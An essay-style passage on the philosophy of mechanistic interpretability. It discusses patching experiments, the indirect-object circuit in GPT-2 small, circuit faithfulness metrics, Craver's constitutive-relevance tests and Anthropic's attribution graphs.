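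Later results were less encouraging. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users wrote. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that some concepts may be spread too widely across a network for the method to find, or that networks may not work with a neat set of human concepts. The DeepMind result is weak evidence for either suggestion, because a method can miss components that exist.

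One risk of Kästner and Crook's reply is that if any pattern can be a component, a researcher who looks long enough will always find one. Bechtel's idea of a working part reduces this risk, because an arbitrary group of neurons would not perform an operation of its own.

So this objection also concerns what networks are, but experiments can answer it, one network and one ability at a time. Kästner and Crook similarly say that networks can be decomposable to a greater or lesser degree, and that researchers can find out how far only by trying to decompose them. The curve circuit is good evidence that some abilities have their own parts within a network, but it is little guide to how much of a large language model's behaviour comes from such parts.

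### Are networks too complex to explain from the bottom up?

Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly argue that AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections. Such systems have emergent properties, which a smaller number of the same components would lack. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of each neuron.

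Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore want interpretability research to start with higher-level patterns, as representation engineering does. They point out that removing entire layers from a model often changes its behaviour little. They think this shows that individual components are less informative than how those components are organised.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) replies that a mechanistic approach does not have to be reductionist. A neuroscientist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple activity within a larger mechanism, then explain the firing itself in terms of ion channels. Both explanations are mechanistic, and the lower level is no more real or important than the higher one. Which level researchers should study depends largely on their goal, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception.

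This is a good answer to the charge of reductionism. If a pattern across thousands of neurons plays a part in an organised process, an explanation that mentions it can be mechanistic. Kästner and Crook even count representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability. Emergence doesn't rule out mechanisms either, since new mechanists expect a whole to do things that its parts cannot do separately. The explanation has to describe how the parts are organised, because the behaviour depends on that organisation.

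Working at a higher level does not make research mechanistic either. If researchers find a direction in a model's activations and use it to make the model more honest, they have shown that the direction influences behaviour. To describe the mechanism, they still need to find out which components produce the direction and how later components use it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also make an argument about compression, which Williams and colleagues' answer does not address. The weights of an advanced model in 2025 took up terabytes, and a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point in 2018, when he said that if simple rules were enough to tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.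 A short explanation also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Kästner and Crook argue that nobody has to examine them one by one, because a pattern can involve many parameters and recur in many places. For some purposes, an explanation doesn't have to describe individual parameters at all.

The curve circuit partly supports each side. A few sentences describe its 50,000 parameters, largely because the same patterns recur at different orientations. But the hand-made version lacked the original's robustness to colours and textures, so the short description had left out part of what the trained network could do. And GPT-3 has 3.5 million times as many parameters as the circuit.

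Studying large models had also been slow. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. The components performed less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format, which suggests that other parts of the model were involved too.

The compression argument, the unusual cases and the slow progress all concern how hard large networks are to study, so they don't show that these networks lack mechanisms.

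However, more time and money might not be enough to understand a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility that networks depend on "alien concepts", which are important to their calculations but which no human could ever understand. They call the opposing conjecture the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, and in its weak form, most of it. They do not argue that either form is true, but they think the field cannot succeed unless at least the weak one is.

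Kästner and Crook are more hopeful, because scientists often invent concepts when they need them. The Circuits researchers borrowed the term "motif" from systems biology for patterns that recur across many neurons. Interpretability researchers can also intervene anywhere in a network with complete precision and build networks that are easier to study, as OpenAI later did with its sparse model.

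## Do ablation and patching experiments show that a component belongs to a mechanism?

Craver's checklist requires each part in a mechanistic explanation to be constitutively relevant, meaning that it belongs to the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon. For neural networks, evidence of this relevance comes mostly from ablation and activation patching.

### How researchers score a patching experiment

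Suppose a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". Researchers often measure the model's preference by the *logit difference*, which here is the raw score for "Mary" minus the raw score for "John". Say the difference is 3 on this sentence, the clean input, and −1 on a corrupted input where Mary gives the drink instead. The negative value means that the model prefers "John" on the corrupted input.

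The researchers then run the corrupted input again, but insert one attention head's activation from the clean run. The logit difference rises to 2. The patching score is the share of the gap between the two runs that this insertion closes:

$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)}=\frac{3}{4}=0.75$$

A score of 0 means the insertion changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. Scores can fall outside this range. For example, a patched logit difference of 4 would give a score of 1.25.

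Two heads' scores can add up to more than 1, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that a head contributes three quarters of the effect. Suppose both heads carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. Inserting either head's clean activation into the corrupted run might score 0.75, for a total of 1.5. But if the researchers instead put one head's corrupted activation into the clean run, the other head would still supply the information, and the logit difference might fall only from 3 to 2.9.

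If the model instead needed both heads, corrupting one would ruin the answer, while restoring only one would do little. Restoring a component therefore tests whether it is enough to bring back the answer in an otherwise corrupted run, and corrupting it tests whether the answer depends on it in an otherwise clean run.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known use of these methods on a language model is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which investigates how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. GPT-2 small is a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The paper calls the task indirect object identification because the missing word names the person who receives something.

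The test sentences came from 15 templates filled in with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the subject's name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, and the average probability of the correct name was 49%.

Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes. In the table below, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

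| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and produce a similar signal |
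| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Help to supply "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

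According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. The information that "John" is a repeat first appears at the second "John". The S-inhibition heads carry it to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend to "Mary".

### Tracing the path backwards

The researchers started at the output and worked backwards with *path patching*, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component that reads it, while path patching changes only what reaches a chosen destination along routes that don't pass through other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences repeat no name, so they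 lack the information needed for the task.

Wang and colleagues first patched each head's direct path to the output. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect, and three of them raised the logit difference. These three heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check whether the heads copied names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For all three, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

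The researchers then found the S-inhibition heads by patching the paths into the name movers' queries. When they patched all four heads together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads could work by passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated these possibilities by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. For example, exchanging the first "John" with "Mary" reverses the positions but keeps John as the subject of the second clause. Reversing only the position information changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing only the name information lowered it to 1.77, and reversing both gave −3.16, almost a mirror image of the original preference. Their summary formula was

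$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each variable is 1 for the original information and −1 for the reversed information ($S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name). Its average error was 7% of the original logit difference. Both kinds of information matter, but position matters more.

The position information came from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching their outputs with altered positions caused at least 88% of the drop seen when patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching in different names at the same positions caused less than 8%. This role was unexpected for induction heads, which in earlier studies had copied the token that followed a previous occurrence of the current token. Here, later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John".

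Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict how to make the model fail. If the model depends on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that Mary's name also occurred twice. The model then preferred the subject's name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. This was a successful prediction about new inputs, although they admit that someone could have thought of such examples without knowing the circuit.

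### Heads that take over

Each class contained several heads with similar roles, so the researchers removed all three name movers to see whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

Other heads had compensated. Some that had made small contributions became the main sources of the correct name. The negative name movers lowered its score less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads with the largest effects that did not belong to another class, and called them backup name movers. Four already behaved much like name movers in the intact model. The other four resembled name movers less, and one of them mostly copied the subject.

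The researchers guessed, but did not test, that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so would favor models that still work when parts are missing.

A simple ablation can therefore be misleading. Someone who removed the name movers and measured only the final preference might have concluded that they hardly mattered, although path patching had shown that they were the largest direct contributors. Someone could also overestimate the backup heads, because their importance after the ablation does not show that they contribute much on an ordinary run.

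### Three tests of the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. They kept its heads intact and replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. They preferred this to setting outputs to zero because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's usual output. They averaged separately for each template to preserve grammatical information. They did not average over the original sentences because each one repeats a name, and the averages would have preserved information about that repetition.

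*Faithfulness* measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the full model's. When everything outside the circuit was replaced, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

*Completeness* asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, and either can produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. But if the researcher removes that circuit from both the explanation and the model, nothing remains of the explanation, and the model still gives the right answer. Wang and colleagues therefore required the circuit $C$ and the model $M$ to perform similarly after losing any set of heads $K$:

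$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K\subseteq C$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference, and $C\setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in $K$. Even if we count only whole heads, 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, far too many to test. The researchers tried random sets and whole classes, and found small gaps. They then searched for the worst sets by adding heads one at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets usually mixed several classes, so nobody could tell from them what the circuit was missing. For example, one set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head.

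*Minimality* requires that each head be needed. Some heads seem useless until the heads that duplicate their work are removed, so the researchers only required that removing a head make a difference after they had removed some other set of heads. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Removing S-inhibition head 8.10 after the other three S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. In the test of backup head 11.9, it fell only from 0.45 to 0.41.

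The best argument against relying on faithfulness alone is a comparison with a simpler circuit. The simpler circuit had 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. But removing heads at random was enough to show that it was less complete. A researcher choosing by faithfulness alone would have picked the circuit that left out more of what the model can use.

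The researchers had studied only attention heads. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little damage, but removing all of them together gave a logit difference of −1.1. So these blocks also matter, which testing them one by one would not have shown.

### How far the scores depend on the method

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, examined how much such scores depend on the design of the experiment. They list six choices:

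- how finely to divide the model, for instance into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them or whole paths
- what value to put in place of the original activation
- whether to do so at every token or only at some
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all six choices the same way. When they varied the choices on published circuits, including the indirect-object circuit, they found that seemingly insignificant changes could alter the faithfulness score considerably.

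Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by keeping or replacing whole heads. This test also keeps any connection between two circuit heads, even one that isn't in the proposed circuit. Cutting individual connections is a stricter test. Similarly, if researchers run a corrupted input and restore only the circuit's activations, the clean signal can still spread through connections outside the circuit. They can prevent this by running the clean input and corrupting every connection outside the circuit.

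Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score partly reflects the researchers' choices, because the ablation determines which task the circuit has to perform. Averaging over sentences with three names leaves intact whatever makes the model predict a name after "gave a drink to", so the circuit only has to select which name. With zero ablation, it would also have to determine that a name should come next. These are different phenomena, so they may have different circuits. The scores are a problem only when researchers describe both experiments as tests of "the circuit" for a task without saying what they removed.

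This explanation covers some of the six choices better than others. Switching from nodes to connections, for example, tests a more detailed claim about how the model does its task, but leaves the task itself unchanged.

### Finding circuits automatically

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used algorithms to find circuits. The simplest approach patches each connection in turn and deletes those with little effect, but this is slow. *Attribution patching* is faster because it estimates the effects from gradients. These estimates can be inaccurate when patching makes a large change, because gradients describe only very small ones. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that the method underestimates the effect of head 4.11, a previous-token head in the indirect-object circuit, by a factor of 4.4. In one test on a task where the model compares numbers, the five heads that attribution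 patching ranked highest overlapped by 70.1% with the top five from real patching. A corrected version of the method raised the overlap to 83.2%.

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) introduced *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods with four tasks and five models. The best methods for locating circuits were attribution methods and mask optimisation, which learns which connections to keep. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the top method was a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, and that gradient-based scores vary a lot from one input to another. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the successful entries in a public competition on the benchmark combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable, possibly because of this variation.

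The methods are improving on the benchmark, but its two circuit scores measure different things. The first is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a circuit can score higher by outperforming the full model. The second measures how far that curve is from 1, so outperforming the model counts as an error. The second is more appropriate for judging constitutive relevance, because a circuit meant to explain what the model does should not perform better than the model.

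*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method, which accounts for interactions between components, with a recent competitor, Matryoshka Attribution. In this comparison, it separates the area above 1 from the rest. Matryoshka Attribution still had a better faithfulness score on the benchmark than an untuned version of the new method.

Other results from 2026 cast doubt on faithfulness as the criterion for choosing a circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four discovery methods 30 times per task, with 100 prompts each time, and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. In some pairs, the more faithful circuit did worse on held-out tests. In one group of these pairs, it did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points. The preferred circuit could also change with the type of ablation, as Miller and colleagues' work would suggest.

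Errors of this kind become more serious when a search optimizes for faithfulness. *MechRL* (2026), for example, trains a program to delete connections from GPT-2 small and rewards it for keeping the remaining circuit faithful. Such a program will exploit any difference between what the faithfulness score measures and what researchers want it to measure.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, replaces the single score with six kinds of test. Some check whether a circuit works in isolation, whether the method finds it again in new samples of data, and whether it still works when the input is paraphrased or contains distracting text. These tests make it harder for a circuit to score well by accident. Whether passing them is enough to count the circuit's components as parts of a mechanism is a philosophical question.

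### Craver's mutual manipulability test

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver argued that a component is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if researchers can change the phenomenon by intervening on the component and can change the component by intervening on the phenomenon. He called this *mutual manipulability*.

He took the idea from neuroscience. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* gives the example of spatial memory in rats. In a *top-down* experiment, researchers put a rat in a familiar maze, so that it uses its spatial memory, and record activity in its hippocampus, a region deep in the brain. In a *bottom-up* experiment, they suppress the hippocampus and see whether the rat still finds its way. If hippocampal activity changes in the first experiment and the rat has trouble finding its way in the second, scientists usually infer that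 the hippocampus is part of the mechanism.

Either experiment could be misleading on its own. Blood flow to parts of the brain increases when people do mental tasks, so a top-down experiment would detect it. But people can still do the task if the increase is prevented, so Craver does not count it as part of the mechanism. Cutting off an animal's oxygen would stop it from remembering anything, but that does not make oxygen supply a component of spatial memory in particular.

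For the bottom-up half, Craver relied on James Woodward's theory of causation, in which a variable X causes a variable Y if an *ideal intervention* on X changes Y. An ideal intervention on X affects Y only through X. If a doctor gives patients a pill along with an encouraging talk, and the talk makes them feel better, their recovery does not show that the pill works. Craver applied the same standard to the top-down half.

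### Why critics called the test incoherent

The top-down half of Craver's test requires ideal interventions on a phenomenon with respect to its parts. The philosophers Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that such interventions are impossible, because a phenomenon contains the activities of its parts. For example, a rat's use of its spatial memory partly consists of what its hippocampus does. Nobody can change the whole activity first and let the change spread to the parts, because changing the whole already involves changing some of them.

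New mechanists also reject the response that the whole causes changes in its parts, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. The pulse in a nerve cell cannot cause its own rising phase, since the rising phase is part of the pulse. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) describes the result as an inconsistent triad, meaning that one cannot accept all three of Woodward's theory, Craver's test and the arguments against causation between levels, at least on the obvious interpretation of each.

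Language models have the same problem. Suppose the phenomenon is GPT-2 completing the sentence with "Mary". To intervene on this phenomenon in Craver's sense, a researcher would have to change it without directly changing any of the heads involved, then check whether the heads changed as a result. This is impossible because the activity of the S-inhibition heads on that run is part of the phenomenon. In practice, a researcher changes the prompt, which affects the heads before there is any completion.

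### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues solved the problem in roughly this way in 2021. They treat a phenomenon as a process with an input and an output. When a worm moves backward after someone touches its head, the touch is the input and the movement is the output. Intervening on the phenomenon means supplying the input, which comes before the parts act and does not contain them.

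They call their new test *matched interlevel experiments*. To show that a component is constitutively relevant, it is enough to obtain three experimental results and meet a matching condition:

- *Inhibitory experiment:* the researcher supplies the input but blocks the component's activity, and the output changes or fails to occur.
- *Excitatory experiment:* the researcher stimulates the component directly, and the output occurs.
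- *Top-down experiment:* the researcher supplies the input, and both the component's activity and the output occur.
- *Matching:* the activity in the bottom-up experiments is of the same kind as in the top-down one, and within an overlapping range.

Matching rules out some mistaken inferences, such as concluding that touching a worm's head kills a certain sensory neuron because touch makes the neuron fire faster and firing extremely fast can kill it. Touch does not kill the neuron because it does not make it fire that fast.

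Together, the experiments show that the component lies on a causal path from the input to the output. Craver and colleagues call this *causal betweenness* and hold that constitutive relevance consists in it. They describe it as a kind of causal mediation, the statistical term for one variable influencing another through a third.

Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for a component to belong to the mechanism. Both of a person's kidneys help to regulate the blood, but removing one usually changes little because the other does more work. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the axle between the pedals, also fails the test because stimulating it can't drive the bicycle forward, even though the bicycle won't go without it.

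### What the new test gives up

Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that the new test abandons both aims of the old one. Craver wanted constitution to be a relation between a whole and its parts, distinct from causation. In the 2021 version, the input causes the component's activity, which causes the output. On their reading, the phenomenon is the relation between input and output, and none of the experiments changes that relation. A tap on the head supplies an input, but changing how the worm responds to taps would require rewiring its nervous system.

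Craver also wanted to distinguish the parts of a mechanism from everything else. A test that is only sufficient cannot do this, because something that fails it may still be a part. The test therefore gives no reason to criticise an explanation for including irrelevant parts. Craver and colleagues deny that the 2007 test was meant as a necessary condition, and the book does describe it as sufficient. But Baumgartner and Casini point out that Craver used the test to exclude things such as blood flow, which requires more than a sufficient condition for being a part.

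Finally, they object that "causally between" is unclear. They consider three interpretations and find that none fits the experiments. The range of things that pass the test is one sign of the difficulty. For example, they cite a 2022 argument that a wearable holographic display is part of the human cognitive process of predicting a protein's structure because the display passes the test.

Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, explain that the *No De-Coupling* theory treats constitution as a dependence relation. Researchers postulate this relation to explain why they never manage to change a phenomenon without also changing some of its components, which is what one would expect if the components constitute the phenomenon. The theory keeps constitution distinct from causation, but researchers have to infer constitution as the best explanation because no particular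 experiment shows it.

Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that the 2021 test turns constitution into causation, but draws a different conclusion. She argues that the classic experiments on the action potential that meet the test's requirements establish only causal mediation. She also considers and rejects several ways to preserve a separate notion of constitution, including an appeal to levels of mechanism. In her view, mechanistic explanations are valuable because scientists have sophisticated methods for investigating complicated causal structures, not because they reveal a special relation between parts and wholes.

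Craver and colleagues might accept some of this, since they welcomed the similarity to causal mediation as a point in their favour. They still want to say that the intermediate steps make up the phenomenon. Şerban challenges them to say what this adds to the claim that the steps come between the phenomenon's beginning and its end. A new mechanist could answer that the steps are parts of the process and that its input and output are not. That is true, but it follows from how one defines the process, and no further experiment could support it.

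In *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, Aizawa asks whether the 2021 test is meant to describe what scientists do or only to state sufficient conditions. In interpretability research, we can check both readings against the same study.

### Testing the indirect-object heads

In the indirect-object task, the input is a sentence with two names, one of them repeated, and the output is a higher score for the name that appears only once. The table applies the 2021 test to three classes of heads, using Wang and colleagues' experiments.

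| Requirement | S-inhibition heads | Name movers | Backup name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory | Met: patching their paths to the name movers lowers the logit difference | Met for their direct paths to the output, but removing all three lowers it by only 5% | Clear mainly after the name movers are gone |
| Excitatory | Largely met: activity from a sentence with the roles exchanged reverses the preference | No direct experiment, only a calculation from the weights | No experiment |
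| Top-down | Met: they attend to the second "John" | Met: they attend mainly to "Mary" | Met, but the eight heads behave differently |
| Matching | Met: the inserted activity comes from a real sentence of the same kind | Open, without the excitatory experiment | Doubtful |

The evidence is strongest for the S-inhibition heads. When Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from a sentence with the two names' roles exchanged, the model preferred "John", the right answer for that sentence. The heads could therefore drive the model to an answer that its own prompt did not support. One could object that the input was never really absent, because the prompt still contained a repeated name.

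A cleaner excitatory experiment would start with a sentence that has three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The researcher would insert the S-inhibition heads' activity from the original sentence. If the account is correct, the model should then favour "Mary" over "John", although the prompt itself gives no reason to prefer either. Wang and colleagues do not report this experiment. They used path patching only in the other direction, from sentences with three names into sentences with two.

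For the name movers, the equivalent test would be to insert their output into the three-name sentence and check whether the score for "Mary" rises. Given the calculation from the weights, it very likely would, and on an algorithmic reading that calculation may be better evidence than another experiment. But the calculation assumes that the head puts all its attention on one name, while in real sentences the average attention weight on the correct name was 0.59.

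The negative name movers do not fit the test well. They are active during the task and removing them changes the output, but stimulating them would make the correct answer less likely, so on a strict reading they fail the excitatory requirement. It seems more sensible to count them as part of the mechanism, just as a brake is part of the mechanism that controls a car's speed even though it only slows the car.

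The backup name movers are the hardest case. As with the second kidney, ablating one component hides the contribution of another. But both kidneys normally work all the time, while most of the backup heads' contribution appears only after researchers damage the model. That contribution may not match anything that happens on an ordinary run, so the matching condition gives a reason not to use it as evidence about such runs.

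Whether these heads belong to the mechanism depends on which phenomenon it is meant to explain. The evidence for most of them is weak if the phenomenon is that the model answers "Mary" under normal conditions, but they clearly belong if it includes the model's ability to answer "Mary" after losing its name movers. Both phenomena are reasonable to explain, but a single list of 26 heads doesn't distinguish between them.

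Matching also matters when choosing an ablation. Setting a head's output to zero may put it in a state that it never enters on any real input, so the damage might not reveal what the head normally does. Substituting an activation from another sentence at least uses a value that the head can produce. An average falls somewhere in between, since the average of many names need not correspond to any name. Miller and colleagues favour averages and real activations over zeros because in practice these replacements keep the model closer to its usual behaviour, and the philosophical test supports the same preference.

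### If mediation is enough

If Şerban is right that constitutive relevance is only causal mediation, a patching study that showed a head to be a mediator would also show that the head belongs to the mechanism. There would be no further fact about parts and wholes to discover. Wang and colleagues already present path patching as a generalisation of causal mediation analysis, which other researchers had applied to language models in 2020.

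However, mediation is very easy to find in a network. For example, the residual stream at the last token, after the final layer, carries everything that affects the next word, so inserting its clean value into a corrupted run gives a patching score of exactly 1. It mediates the entire effect, but this doesn't explain how the model chose "Mary". A single head's score is more informative, because the head could have had no effect, but it comes from the same type of experiment.

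So even on Şerban's view, a patching study that establishes mediation provides only part of a mechanistic explanation. It shows that the effect passes through a component, but not what the component does or how it works with the others. Wang and colleagues went further by separating position information from name information and tracing which heads sent information to which other heads. But they could not say exactly what the position signal consists of, or why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

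If Şerban is wrong and constitution is a separate relation, the existing experiments are less conclusive. On Baumgartner and Casini's view, changing the prompt does not change the phenomenon, just as tapping the worm does not change how it responds to taps. The nearest equivalent to rewiring the worm would be retraining GPT-2 to complete such sentences with the subject's name, then checking which heads had changed. If researchers repeated this in many ways and every change in the behaviour came with a change in some of the 26 heads, they would have the kind of evidence that No De-Coupling requires. If the behaviour changed while those heads stayed the same, they would have to look for its other components, perhaps in the MLP blocks.

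## How much may a circuit analysis leave out and still explain?

A patching study can show that a component belongs to a mechanism without describing most of that mechanism. Some researchers have therefore proposed a stricter definition of mechanistic interpretability that requires an explanation to trace a complete causal path from a model's input to its output through its internal representations. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe attributed this definition to papers by Atticus Geiger, Aaron Mueller and their colleagues, but noted that few others had adopted it.

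The induction head alone does not meet this standard. On "ABABA", it attends to an earlier B and copies it forward, which is only one step on the path. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, a full account must also explain how the model recognizes that the input repeats a two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting B.

The last step needs explaining in a large model, because later layers can strengthen or override what the head writes into the residual stream. But the model may not need to identify a pattern. The induction procedure only needs each B to carry a record of the token before it, which the previous-token head supplies. In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, the two heads and the input and output weights therefore form a nearly complete path. In GPT-2, many other components act before, between and after the heads, so the same account covers much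 less of the computation.

The definition also doesn't specify how much detail each step needs. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves think a complete explanation of a complicated causal system would be burdensome, and that people usually mention only the causes closest to the outcome. An analysis has to leave something out, so researchers need a way to decide which omissions are acceptable.

### Which details matter?

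Craver denies that more detail always makes a mechanistic explanation better, though his critics often attribute that view to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that scientists often have good practical reasons to omit details.

Craver and Kaplan (2020) argue that a complete explanation contains everything relevant to the phenomenon and nothing else. On their view, adding a relevant detail improves an explanation, other things being equal, but adding an irrelevant one does not. They make relevance more precise by describing the phenomenon as a contrast between what happened and some alternative.

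Which features of a language model help explain its answer depends on the contrast. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that suppressing the features for Dallas made the model name the capitals of other states, while suppressing features that promote the names of capitals made it give answers that were not capitals. The Dallas features are therefore relevant to why the model said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", and the capital features to why it said "Austin" rather than the name of a city that is not a capital, such as "Houston".

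Craver and Kaplan need to say how many levels of detail an explanation should include. Each part of a mechanism has parts of its own, which also affect the result, so it might seem that adding another level always improves the explanation. They could reply that once we know what a part does in the relevant conditions, knowing how it does so adds nothing to the explanation of the contrast being explained.

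In 2013, Arnon Levy and Bechtel made a stronger case for leaving things out. They argued that some behaviour depends on the pattern of connections in a mechanism, and that we understand this behaviour better by ignoring what the parts are made of. They drew on research into network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in biological networks. In one motif, the coherent feedforward loop, A activates C both directly and through B. If C needs both signals and B takes time to build up, a brief burst of A will not switch C on. This explanation works for any parts with those properties, and listing the molecules in a particular cell would make the reason harder to see.

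Craver and Kaplan can accept the example, since the molecules' other properties make no difference to whether C switches on. But Levy and Bechtel think abstraction improves the explanation itself by exposing the organisation, whereas Craver and Kaplan think abstraction is useful but its benefits are not explanatory.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same wiring in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for Texas promote "Austin" both directly and through other features. But the biological explanation does not apply there, because it depends on a delay that filters out brief bursts, and a single run of the model has no such bursts. An abstract description of an organisation is useful only if it keeps the properties that produce the behaviour.

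Neither view says what to do with a detail that is relevant but has a tiny effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a measure that could help. They call an explanation $E$ "hard to vary" if it is at a local maximum of

$$hv(E)=\log \mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data and $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. Suppose we measure complexity in bits and use logarithms to base 2. A detail that takes 10 bits to state is then worth adding only if it makes the data more than $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as probable. This would exclude some weak causes that Craver and Kaplan would include. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a continuous chain of causes, so researchers could not use simplicity to excuse a missing step.

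### Building a replacement model

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025), are a good test of these ideas because their developers documented the omissions in detail. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes to produce one token on one prompt.

Neurons are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained an auxiliary network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the model's MLP blocks with features instead. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

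$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the approximation of the MLP block's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder is trained to match the real outputs, with a penalty for using many features at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

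Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on an 18-layer research model, using text where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's only half the time.

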